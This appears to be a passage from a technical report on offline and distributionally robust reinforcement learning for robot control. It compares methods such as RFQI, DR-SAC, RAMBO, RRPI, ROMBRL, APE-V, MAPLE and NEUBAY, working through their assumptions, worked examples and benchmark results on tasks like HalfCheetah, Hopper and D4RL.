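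RFQI may have done so much better than FQI partly because a smaller discount makes overestimates spread less, a benefit unrelated to physics. At the foot of the ramp, the false estimate of 7 raised the preceding state's target to 6.3 with a discount of 0.9, but it would contribute only 3.15 with a discount of 0.45. BCQ's restriction to familiar actions could also keep a short-sighted policy from taking reckless actions.

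Errors in $g$ are another possible cause. Every threshold gives a lower bound on the worst case, so a wrong threshold can only lower the average target. If the next value is certain to be 10 and $\rho$ is 0.2, the correct threshold gives a next value of 8, while thresholds of 8 and 12 give 6.4 and 7.6. Because $g$ is a small network, it probably makes larger errors for actions whose next value is hard to predict, which would penalize those actions. Running FQI with smaller discounts could separate these explanations, but Panaganti and colleagues kept the discount at 0.99 for both methods.

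A distance that accounts for how far apart two states are, such as the Wasserstein distance, would better measure the effect of a stiffer joint. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the distance it moves, so a foot one millimeter lower would count as a small change and a fall as a large one.

### Robots without a fail state

The fail-state assumption suits CartPole and Hopper, whose episodes end when the pole or the robot falls. HalfCheetah's episodes continue after a fall, so the robot can land on its back and keep receiving rewards, some of them negative. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply to HalfCheetah.

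The effect on the policy may be small, though. If the lowest value of any state is $m$ instead of 0, the exact robust target has an extra term, $\gamma\rho m$, which is the same for every state and action. In a task that never ends, leaving out this constant shifts all Q-values equally and doesn't change which action is best, as long as $g$ can take values as low as $m$. For HalfCheetah, the reduced discount is probably a bigger concern than the missing fail state.

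The assumption can do harm in a task that ends in success. Suppose the delivery robot receives a negative reward for every second until it arrives. Arrival then has a value of 0, the highest possible. If the next state is worth −10 and $\rho$ is 0.2, RFQI multiplies −10 by 0.8 and gets −8. Its supposed worst case is then better than the nominal one, because it treats the robot as if it sometimes jumped straight to its destination.

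Later theoretical work has loosened the fail-state assumption but still needs a similar one. Lu and colleagues require only that the lowest worst-case value be 0, which can hold without a state of permanent failure. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) still calls the fail-state assumption standard, but needs it only for total variation sets.

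### What the data must cover

Lu and colleagues use a simple example to show why some such assumption is necessary when a learner collects its own data. A system has a good state, which it never leaves under $P_0$, and a bad state with two actions, one of which is more likely to lead back to the good state. Under the worst-case model, the system moves from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$. A learner that starts in the good state and sees only transitions from $P_0$ never learns which action is more likely to lead back. If the bad state is reachable under $P_0$ but extremely rare, the learner still needs an impractical amount of data. An offline dataset also lacks this information if its behavior policy never reached the bad state.

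RFQI's theorem avoids this problem by requiring data that covers every policy. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need less. Their method first uses the data to build a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}$, which contains all the models that are close, on the recorded states and actions, to the one that fits the data best. It then chooses the policy

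$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\ \min_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)}J(\pi;\tilde P),$$

where $\Phi(P)$ is the uncertainty set around $P$. The minimum over $\hat{\mathcal P}$ guards against having misjudged the nominal physics because of limited data, and more data makes this region smaller. The minimum over $\Phi(P)$ guards against a change at deployment, and no amount of nominal data makes that set smaller. Blanchet and colleagues call the combination double pessimism. An ordinary offline method has only the pessimism about data, while RFQI's theory has only the pessimism about physics. RAMBO, a later method in this report, builds its set purely from how well models fit the data.

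With double pessimism, the data needs to cover only the best robust policy $\pi^*$, but it must do so under every model in the uncertainty set. Blanchet and colleagues call this robust partial coverage and measure it with the coefficient

$$C^*=\max_{h,\;P\in\Phi(P_0)}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_h^{\beta}}\left[\left(\frac{d_{P,h}^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\beta}(s,a)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $d_h^{\beta}$ is the distribution of states and actions at step $h$ in the data, and $d_{P,h}^{\pi^*}$ is the one that $\pi^*$ would produce under the model $P$. The policy's shortfall from $\pi^*$ is at most $\sqrt{C^*}$ times a total estimation error. For the models studied in the paper, this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. A dataset with four times the coefficient thus needs four times as many episodes for the same guarantee. The result covers how much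 data is enough, but not how to compute the double minimum for a real robot.

Partial coverage is also a stronger assumption than its name suggests. A total variation set that allows jumps to new states includes models that can send the system to any state. After the first step, $C^*$ is then finite only if the data includes the best action in every state. For a robot ramp, the data would need to include skids, near-falls and every other situation the worst model could produce, each with a good response.

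Theorists have also tried to make the uncertainty sets more realistic. In a $d$-rectangular linear model, every transition distribution is a weighted mixture of the same $d$ basic distributions, and the uncertainty set varies those basic distributions instead of varying the transitions for each state and action separately. A change in one basic distribution, such as skidding, then affects all the states and actions that share it. Lu and colleagues describe several studies of such models from 2024, two of them for offline data and one, by Liu and Xu, for a learner that collects its own data and still needs a fail state. These models require the physics to be linear in features known in advance, which is rarely true of a legged robot.

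### Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, apply the worst-case idea to SAC and compare the result with RFQI, which Chen and colleagues also included in their 2026 comparison. Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic (DR-SAC) measures changes in the physics by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb E_P[\log(P/P_0)]$, and allows divergences of up to $\delta$. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the worst expected next value is

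$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

As in RFQI, a network learns the best $\beta$ for each state and action. But the logarithm is outside the average, so a single recorded next state no longer gives an unbiased estimate. Cui and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder to generate several possible next states for each recorded action.

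DR-SAC did better than RFQI in most of the tests. In CartPole, both scored the maximum of 500 without changes, but DR-SAC's score fell less when random actions replaced some of the commands. In a simulated moon landing with engine power changed by 20%, DR-SAC scored 240, while every other method fell below 180. When the wind changed in that simulation, RFQI did worse than plain FQI. DR-SAC also trained faster, taking 4 minutes on CartPole, 36 on the moon landing and 32 on a robot arm, compared with 93, 238 and 159 for RFQI. RFQI used 1,000 gradient steps for each update of $g$ and performed worse with fewer.

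The comparison probably understates what RFQI can do. Cui and colleagues tuned the size of the uncertainty set for DR-SAC and used the same value for RFQI, although the two methods measure distance on different scales. In CartPole that radius was 0.75, larger than any Panaganti and colleagues had tried. RFQI and FQI also performed poorly on HalfCheetah and a swinging pendulum even when the environment was unchanged. Cui and colleagues suspect that BCQ's restriction to familiar actions works poorly on their data, because 30% to 50% of the recorded actions were random. On HalfCheetah they compared DR-SAC only with SAC, and the gain was modest. With joint damping changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC's score stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950.

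DR-SAC has a similar problem with deterministic simulators. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any model that reaches a state $P_0$ cannot reach, so if $P_0$ allows only one next state, the set contains only the nominal model. The formula then reduces to $V(s')-\beta\delta$, which is highest at $\beta=0$. This makes the target the same as SAC's, so DR-SAC would add no robustness if it used the exact nominal physics.

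DR-SAC's gains in such simulators must come from its approximations. The source is probably the autoencoder, whose generated next states vary even where the real one does not. An inaccurate $\beta$ would also lower the targets, but Cui and colleagues tested a version on the pendulum that solves for $\beta$ separately at each state and action, and it was about as robust. If the autoencoder is the source, DR-SAC is guarding against the spread of its own model's predictions. That spread depends on how the autoencoder was trained and may not resemble the effect of a longer pendulum or a stiffer joint.

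## RAMBO and whether pessimism already protects against changed physics

In DR-SAC, a learned model of the next state may be an accidental source of robustness. Model-based offline methods also learn such a model and train the policy partly inside it. One of them, RAMBO, looks for the policy that does best under the worst model that fits the data. This is formally the same kind of problem that RFQI addresses, but this kind of pessimism protects against changed physics only if the change mainly harms actions that the data covers poorly.

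### MOPO's penalty for uncertainty

A model-based method first fits a network $\hat P(s',r|s,a)$ to the dataset by maximum likelihood, making the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. It then starts from recorded states, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on these imagined transitions together with the real ones. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) argues that this suits offline learning because every recorded transition helps train the model, even one without a reward, and because the model can predict the results of actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

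Those predictions may be wrong, and training tends to steer the policy toward errors that raise the return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. If the model wrongly predicts that the delivery robot climbs the ramp safely at speed 3, the policy will learn to drive at speed 3.

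MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ must be at least as large as the model's error, $\sum_{s'}|\hat P(s'|s,a)-P_0(s'|s,a)|$. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, a wrong prediction can change the expected next value by at most $u\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalized return in the model is therefore never higher than the true return:

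$$J(\pi;P_0)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This $\lambda$ is very conservative. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it equals 99, so an error bound of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the whole maximum reward. Practical versions tune $\lambda$ instead, as *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) does when it combines MOPO's penalty with PPO for real robots.

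Nobody knows the true $u$ either, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance the learned model predicts. Later methods typically use the disagreement within an ensemble, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined episode once the uncertainty passes a threshold, whereas MOPO's softer penalty lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

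### How RAMBO trains its model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty, because such estimates can be unreliable for neural networks. They change the model's predictions instead of the reward. The objective, which comes from theoretical work by Uehara and Sun, is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}}J(\pi;\hat P),\qquad \mathcal M_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{\hat P:\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[D_{TV}(\hat P_{ML},\hat P)^2\big]\le\xi\Big\},$$

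where $\hat P_{ML}$ is the model that fits the data best. The set limits only the average distance over recorded states and actions. For an action that the log doesn't contain, a model in the set can predict anything.

If the set contains the true physics, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's true return. Under Uehara and Sun's theory, the resulting policy also does nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions the dataset covers.

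Finding the exact worst model is too hard, so RAMBO trains the model with parameters $\phi$ to minimize a simpler loss:

$$L(\phi)=w\,J(\pi;\hat P_\phi)-\mathbb E_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat P_\phi(s',r|s,a)\big].$$

The left-hand term lowers the policy's return in the model, and the other term keeps the model close to the data. To lower the return, RAMBO uses the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P_\phi}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))\,\nabla_\phi\log\hat P_\phi(s',r|s,a)\big].$$

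The bracket is positive when an outcome is better than expected, so a step against this gradient makes such outcomes less likely and bad outcomes more likely.

Suppose the robot reached the top in 90% of the recorded attempts at speed 2, and that reaching the top is worth 10 and tipping over is worth 0. Rigter and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.0003 or 0. If we consider only this step and ignore how they rescale the terms, a weight of 0.0003 lowers the predicted chance of success from 0.9 to about 0.8997. At speed 3, no recorded data limits the change, so the predicted chance can fall to 0.

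Training begins with an ordinary maximum-likelihood model and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the model for two or five steps from recorded states, and store the imagined transitions.
2. Update the policy and its Q-function with SAC, using real and imagined data.
3. Update the model with the loss above, using the new Q-function to judge which outcomes are bad.

The pessimism therefore increases gradually. Rigter and colleagues suggest this helps the policy avoid poor local optima. On a small test problem where the policy chooses a single action, RAMBO scored 1.49 and COMBO, which applies a CQL-style penalty to imagined data, scored 1.41.

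### RAMBO's benchmark results

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL. The table gives total normalized scores over twelve datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and over six for the four-legged robot in mazes.

| Method | Running, 12 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| RAMBO, no adversarial updates | 694.4 | 45.8 |
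| MOReL | 773.0 | 0.0 |
| COMBO | 769.7 | 137.6 |
| CQL | 767.4 | 303.6 |
| TD3+BC | 698.5 | 163.8 |
| MOPO | 413.4 | 0.0 |

RAMBO had the highest total score on the running tasks but did badly in the mazes, possibly because model-based policies are too aggressive and hit the walls. It was also weaker on medium-expert data, scoring 68.3 on Walker2d compared with 109.4 for CQL.

The adversarial updates raised the running total by 132 points, so pessimism about the model helps under the original physics, although a weight of 0 gave the best result on some datasets. RAMBO can also be hard to tune. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* reports severely underestimated Q-values and exploding gradients after slight changes to RAMBO's settings.

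### The argument that pessimism is robustness

RAMBO and robust Markov decision processes both choose a policy by its return under the worst model in a set. That return is a lower bound for every model in the set, so it also holds at deployment if the physics there lies in RAMBO's set. This is true whether the best-fitting model is wrong because there was too little data or because the physics has since changed, as when rain makes a ramp slippery. With little data the set is wide and may well include the slippery ramp.

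Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, treat offline learning as a robust decision problem in this way. They suggest their method is more resilient to extreme changes in the transitions than one that optimizes a percentile of the possible outcomes.

Rigter and colleagues distinguish RAMBO from methods for robust decision processes. They note that those methods usually take the uncertainty set as given, whereas RAMBO assumes a dataset from the true environment. RAMBO's set therefore has to contain the physics that produced the data, but the theory doesn't require it to contain any other physics.

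### Why the two sets differ

As the dataset grows, a much smaller set is enough to contain the nominal physics. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the necessary radius for a similar set. When the number of states is finite, the radius is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data divided by the number of transitions. Ten times as many records of the same pairs therefore reduce the radius to roughly a tenth. The paper's result for continuous states is similar but assumes that each recorded pair occurs very many times, which is unrealistic for a robot's log.

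A set meant to cover rain must keep its size however many dry climbs the log contains, as RFQI's fixed-radius set does.

MOPO's bound leads to the same conclusion. Let $\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}|P'(s'|s,a)-P_0(s'|s,a)|$ be the difference between the new physics $P'$ and the old. By the triangle inequality, the model's error under the new physics is at most $u+\Delta$. A lower bound on the return after the change therefore needs the reward

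$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\big(u(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)\big).$$

More nominal data can reduce $u$ but has no effect on $\Delta$, which MOPO's penalty leaves out. Adding a uniform penalty wouldn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, as with RFQI's missing constant. A designer has to know which actions the change affects most, and can't learn this from the nominal data.

In RAMBO's practical loss, however, the likelihood term is an average, so with a fixed weight $w$, ten times as many records in the same proportions leave the best compromise at about 0.8997. RAMBO's pessimism about recorded actions therefore doesn't vanish as the log grows, but it was tiny to begin with. Almost all of RAMBO's pessimism concerns actions outside the data, while a change in physics can do the most harm to the action with the most records.

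### A fast action and a slow one

The difference can change which action a policy chooses. Suppose a fast action is worth 10 under the original physics and 2 after a change, and a slow one is worth 8 in both cases. A pessimistic learner sees only the original physics and scores each action by its average value minus a penalty that depends on the number of samples $n$:

$$\text{score}=\text{value}-\frac{10}{\sqrt n}.$$

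The worst-case rule scores each action by the lower of its two values, 2 for the fast action and 8 for the slow one, so it always picks the slow one.

| Samples (fast / slow) | Pessimistic score, fast | Pessimistic score, slow | Pessimistic choice | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 25 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 8 − 2 = 6 | fast | slow |
| 16 / 10,000 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 8 − 0.1 = 7.9 | slow | slow |

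With 10,000 fast samples and 25 slow ones, the pessimistic learner picks the fast action and gets 2 after the change instead of 8. Stronger pessimism would not correct this, because if $c$ replaces the 10 in the penalty, the fast action leads by $2+0.19c$, which grows with $c$.

The two rules agree with 16 fast samples and 10,000 slow ones only because the fragile action is also the rare one. They disagree once the log contains 23 fast samples. Collecting more data from the original environment can therefore make a pessimistic policy less robust, even though its estimates become more accurate. The robustness of pessimistic methods also depended heavily on their training data in the actuator-fault tests.

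The worst-case rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing that the fast action will be worth 2. Dann and colleagues note that robust control often requires a known uncertainty set, which is unavailable when the model is learned from data. A badly chosen set also helps little. If its worst case halves the value of both actions, the scores are 5 and 4, and the rule still picks the fast action.

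Blanchet and colleagues' double pessimism combines the two kinds of caution. In the case with 10,000 fast samples, subtracting the data penalties from the worst-case values gives 1.9 for the fast action and 6 for the slow one. The combined rule therefore picks the slow action, even though it has only 25 samples, but someone still has to specify the change.

### RRPI: a robust objective without a changed test

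Lin and colleagues' Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI) trains an ensemble of dynamics models. For each imagined or recorded action, it updates the Q-function with the ensemble member whose prediction gives the lowest value. A further term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Lin and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method never lowers the worst-case return from one round to the next.

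RRPI averaged 89.1 over 18 D4RL datasets. The next best method, PMDB, averaged 88.2, and RAMBO averaged 68.0. When Lin and colleagues used a randomly chosen model instead of the worst one, scores fell by 1% to 72% and usually varied much more between runs.

All of these tests used the original simulators, without added noise or changed parameters. They show that the worst-case update helps with ordinary offline learning, but they don't measure the claimed resilience to changed transitions. Lin and colleagues also show that Q-values fall where the models disagree. This is evidence that the policy avoids unfamiliar actions, which is the purpose of pessimism.

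Their description of the method supports the distinction between the two sets. They write that where data is plentiful, the models' predictions converge and the update becomes nearly the same as under the nominal physics. For example, if every model in the ensemble was trained on dry climbs at speed 2, even the worst of them predicts a dry ramp.

### ROMBRL: a test with noise

Chen, Xu and colleagues did change the test conditions. Their method, ROMBRL, has the same kind of objective as RAMBO but limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best-fitting model to a radius $\epsilon$. RAMBO updates the policy as if the model will stay fixed, while ROMBRL's update also estimates how the worst-case model will change when the policy changes. On Walker2d's medium data, adding this estimate gave only a small improvement until the update also accounted for changes in how strictly training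 enforces the radius.

At test time, they multiplied the change in each state variable by a random factor:

$$s_{t+1,k}=s_{t,k}+(1+0.05\,z_{t,k})\,\Delta s_{t,k},\qquad z_{t,k}\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

If a joint would normally turn by 0.2 radians in a step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe adding it to the simulator's dynamics, which makes it a random dynamics shift, although they call it measurement noise. They did not change friction, mass or motor strength. The noise averages zero and changes at every step, so its effects can partly cancel, unlike those of a weak motor.

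The table gives their averages over nine datasets.

| Method | Original simulator | With 5% noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | +0.6% |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | −3.6% |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | −11.1% |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | −12.1% |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | −19.1% |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | −20.2% |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | −26.6% |

RAMBO lost far more than CQL here, even though RAMBO, unlike CQL, optimizes for the worst case over models. But the comparison between the two columns is unreliable because Chen, Xu and colleagues took the other methods' noise-free scores from a public code library. The losses may therefore include differences between training runs.

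RAMBO's results suggest that this matters. About three-quarters of its loss relative to the scores Rigter and colleagues published comes from two Walker2d datasets. Trained on Walker2d medium data, it scored 13.7 under noise, compared with 86.9 in the original paper. It scored 80.9 under the same noise when trained on medium-replay data for the same robot, close to the original 85.0. The noise may have exposed a fragile gait in the policy trained on medium data, or training may have failed. Testing each trained policy with and without noise would show which happened.

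ROMBRL's high score under noise is more reliable than the size of its lead. It ranked first or second on 11 of 12 datasets, and on Hopper it scored at least as well with 10% noise as with 5%, though this also suggests that the noise is not a very demanding test. Chen, Xu and colleagues also ran tests on three control tasks for a fusion reactor, again adding noise to the simulator that generated the data. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL and 167.6 for RAMBO, whose results varied widely between runs.

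The most relevant experiment for the argument about pessimism varied ROMBRL's radius on a single Hopper dataset. A small radius was enough with 5% noise. With 20% noise, a radius of 1 gave worse results, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance. The radius the policy needed therefore depended on the size of the disturbance, whereas a radius calculated from the data would have been the same each time because the dataset didn't change. In their main tests, Chen, Xu and colleagues also set the radius to 10 by hand instead of using the formula from their theory.

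## APE-V and policies that adapt during deployment

Most of the methods so far produce a static policy. If an action fails and leaves the state unchanged, a deterministic static policy will repeat it indefinitely. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that being static is a weakness even if the environment hasn't changed since the data was collected. They prove that the best policy for an offline problem generally uses what it has observed since deployment began, and that a static policy can perform far worse, however pessimistic it is.

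### The argument from ambiguous data

The argument has three premises:

1. A limited dataset is consistent with several environments, which agree on the recorded states and actions but differ elsewhere. Given a prior belief about environments $M$, the data leaves a posterior distribution $P(M|\mathcal D)$.
2. The policy should maximize its average return over these environments, $\mathbb E_{M\sim P(M|\mathcal D)}[J(\pi;M)]$.
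3. At deployment, the policy faces one of these environments without knowing which, and every transition it observes is evidence about the answer.

Deployment is a partially observable problem even with perfect sensors, because the policy cannot observe which environment it is in. The best policy for such a problem generally depends on the history, but Ghosh and colleagues show that here it needs only the current state and a belief, which records how the probability of each environment has changed since deployment began.

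The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because maximizing average performance can favor risks that maximizing worst-case performance would rule out. But adapting can also improve worst-case performance if the environment stays fixed during an episode. RFQI's state-action-rectangular uncertainty set is an exception. Experience in one state there gives no information about the worst case in another, so a static policy can be optimal.

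The proof uses a corridor with an exit at one end. The robot starts in the middle, $n$ steps from either end, and gets a reward of −1 per step. The data doesn't cover either end, so the exit is equally likely to be at each. An adaptive policy walks to one end and turns back if it finds no exit. With $n=10$ this takes either 10 or 30 steps, an average of 20. A static policy that always goes right never gets out if the exit is on the left. Choosing a random direction at every step takes 300 steps on average, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no static policy can average fewer than 50. In general, the adaptive policy averages $2n$ steps, while a static policy averages at least $n^2/2$. Pessimism doesn't help because both directions are equally uncertain.

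### Four doors, one of them unlocked

In another example, a robot must leave a room with four doors. An image shows which door is unlocked, but a policy trained on a limited set of images may misread a new one. Suppose that, after training, the policy assigns the four doors probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A static policy pushes the most likely door for the whole episode and gets out 40% of the time. An adaptive policy tries that door, finds it locked and rules it out, which raises the probability of the next door from 0.3 to 0.5. It gets out 70% of the time with two tries and always gets out with four.

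A pessimistic static policy may not try any door. Suppose one Q-network gives the right-hand door a value of 10 and the upper door 0, another gives the opposite values, and both give standing still a value of 4. Each door averages 5, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0, which is less than 4, so the policy stands still. In experiments, Ghosh and colleagues found that their pessimistic policy tended to get stuck before trying a door and did worse than a single network.

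### How APE-V updates its belief

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm is called Adaptive Policies with Ensembles of Value functions (APE-V). It trains $K$ Q-networks, each representing one possible environment, and gives each a weight $b_k$. All the weights are $1/K$ at the start of an episode. After each transition, APE-V multiplies every weight by a factor that depends on the network's prediction error and rescales the weights to add up to 1:

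$$b_k'\ \propto\ b_k\exp\Big(-\big[Q_k(s,b,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}Q_k(s',b,a')\big]^2\Big).$$

Suppose two networks start with weights of 0.5, and after one step their errors are 1.5 and 0.5. The factors are $e^{-2.25}=0.11$ and $e^{-0.25}=0.78$, so the weights become 0.12 and 0.88.

The policy takes the state and the weights $b$ as input. During training, APE-V pairs recorded transitions with randomly drawn weights, and the policy learns to maximize $\sum_k b_kQ_k(s,b,a)$. Each Q-network trains toward $r+\gamma Q_k(s',b',a')$, where $b'$ denotes the updated weights. The value of trying a door therefore accounts for how the policy will change its behavior if the door is locked. During deployment, APE-V updates only $b$ and keeps the networks fixed.

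APE-V doesn't model the probability of the observed transition, so it uses the prediction error instead. This error can't distinguish two environments whose physics differ but whose rewards and values match. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten makes the exponent a hundred times larger.

### APE-V's results

Ghosh and colleagues built the door task with photographs of airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and gave each policy 50 steps to get out. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often succeeded even when only one of its five networks had classified the image correctly. Updating the weights also improved an ensemble that had not been trained to adapt, but by less. The policy trained for adaptation tried nearby doors first, which saved steps.

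After training on 200 Procgen mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new mazes, compared with 23% for a pessimistic ensemble and 24% for a single network. After training on 1,000, it solved 79% and the other two each solved 75%, a difference of only about one standard deviation across four seeds.

On D4RL's running tasks, adaptation made little difference. The table gives average normalized scores, with the number of datasets in parentheses.

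| Data | CQL | SAC-N | APE-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (3) | 17.7 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| Medium (2) | 59.5 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Medium-replay (3) | 42.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Medium-expert (3) | 90.7 | 109.6 | 105.7 |

SAC-N averaged 73.3 over all 11 datasets, and APE-V averaged 72.7. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave several distinct possibilities to choose between. But on Walker2d's medium data, the adaptive policy did better than any single member of its ensemble, so changing the weights during the episode helped there.

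APE-V still relies on pessimism in these tests. Each ensemble member is a SAC-N agent, and the members differ in how many Q-networks they use, so the belief mostly determines how pessimistic the policy is.

### MAPLE: learning to recognize the right model

*Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a model-based version of the idea, called MAPLE. In the paper's example, a policy can earn a reward of 1 each time it goes around a loop. At one point in the loop, an action missing from the data leads either to a state with a reward of 100 or to one with a reward of −20. A policy constrained to stay close to the data never tries that action. The ideal version of MAPLE builds a model for each possibility and trains a policy for each model. At deployment, it tries the unknown action and discards the models that the outcome contradicts. It then earns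 100 on every loop if the action leads to the good state, and otherwise loses 20 only once.

Chen, Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the advantage of an adaptive policy $\pi_a$ over a constrained one $\pi_c$:

$$J(\pi_a)-J(\pi_c)\ \ge\ \Delta_c-\Delta_p-\gamma^{N+1}\Delta_s.$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is how far the constrained policy falls short of the best one, $\Delta_p$ is the reward lost while exploring for at most $N$ steps, and $\Delta_s$ is the future value lost because exploring left the system in a worse state. Adapting is worthwhile if the constrained policy is poor and mistakes do little harm.

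The practical version of MAPLE trains 20 dynamics models from different random initializations and keeps 14. A recurrent network condenses recent states and actions into a vector, which the policy receives with the current state. Because the policy trains in all 14 models, it learns to infer from this vector which model it is in. MAPLE still subtracts MOPO's uncertainty penalty from the reward, with a smaller weight, and limits simulated runs to ten steps.

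On 12 D4RL datasets, MAPLE averaged 50.1 and MOPO 36.2. MOPO with MAPLE's looser settings but without its memory averaged 34.2, so the gain came from adaptation, not from weaker pessimism. CQL averaged slightly higher, at 52.4, mainly because MAPLE did poorly on some Hopper and Walker2d datasets.

A larger version with 200 models and 20-step runs averaged 61.3 but took ten times as long to train. The number of models limits how far the policy can safely explore in them. On Walker2d's medium data with 50 models, lengthening the imagined runs from 10 to 40 steps lowered the score from about 70 to below MOPO's, although rewards inside the models stayed similar. Chen, Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to its models and failed to identify the real simulator. With 200 models, the score recovered to about 80.

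### Removing the penalty altogether

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that APE-V and MAPLE remain pessimistic. The method in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which combines a belief over models with tree search, also remains pessimistic. NEUBAY, the method Ni, Derman and colleagues propose, maximizes the average return over an ensemble of 100 models without a penalty.

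An example with two slot machines and 100 pulls illustrates the benefit of adapting. The data covers only one machine, which pays out half the time. A policy trained with a strong enough penalty for uncertainty stays with that machine, while an adaptive policy tries the other one and then stays with whichever pays out more often. If the unknown machine pays out 10% of the time and the adaptive policy needs ten pulls to find out, it loses 4 payouts on average. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the adaptive policy can gain up to 40 payouts on average.

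Without pessimism, overestimated Q-values become a problem again. NEUBAY's solution is to imagine much longer runs. After $H$ imagined steps, the training target for the first action is effectively

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_H,\hat a_H),$$

where $\hat h_H$ is the imagined history. With a discount of 0.99, the possibly inflated Q-value has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.007 after 500. NEUBAY ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, and its runs often last hundreds of steps. Ending runs earlier, at the level of disagreement that 90% of the recorded transitions stay below, reduced the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. NEUBAY therefore still depends on measuring uncertainty, but uses it to decide how long to trust a model and not to lower the reward.

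Ni, Derman and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL. On D4RL's running tasks, its average of 80.1 was close to the 83.6 of the best pessimistic method, VIPO. On NeoRL, it scored 64.7, compared with 73.3 for VIPO. On maze tasks with a four-legged robot, it scored 28.8, while the best model-based alternative scored 64.9.

NEUBAY's results depended strongly on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 narrow ones. On Hopper's medium data, adding a pessimism penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8.

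The next table shows average scores after adding a penalty or removing the policy's memory. The rows for the robot hand and the mazes leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Small penalty | Large penalty | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

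Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference on the running tasks, and NEUBAY did slightly better without it on NeoRL. Its good scores on those tasks are therefore stronger evidence that long imagined runs can replace a penalty than that adapting helps. The comparison between versions with and without a penalty is also biased toward the one without, because Ni, Derman and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version, using returns in the true environment, and kept them when they added the penalty.

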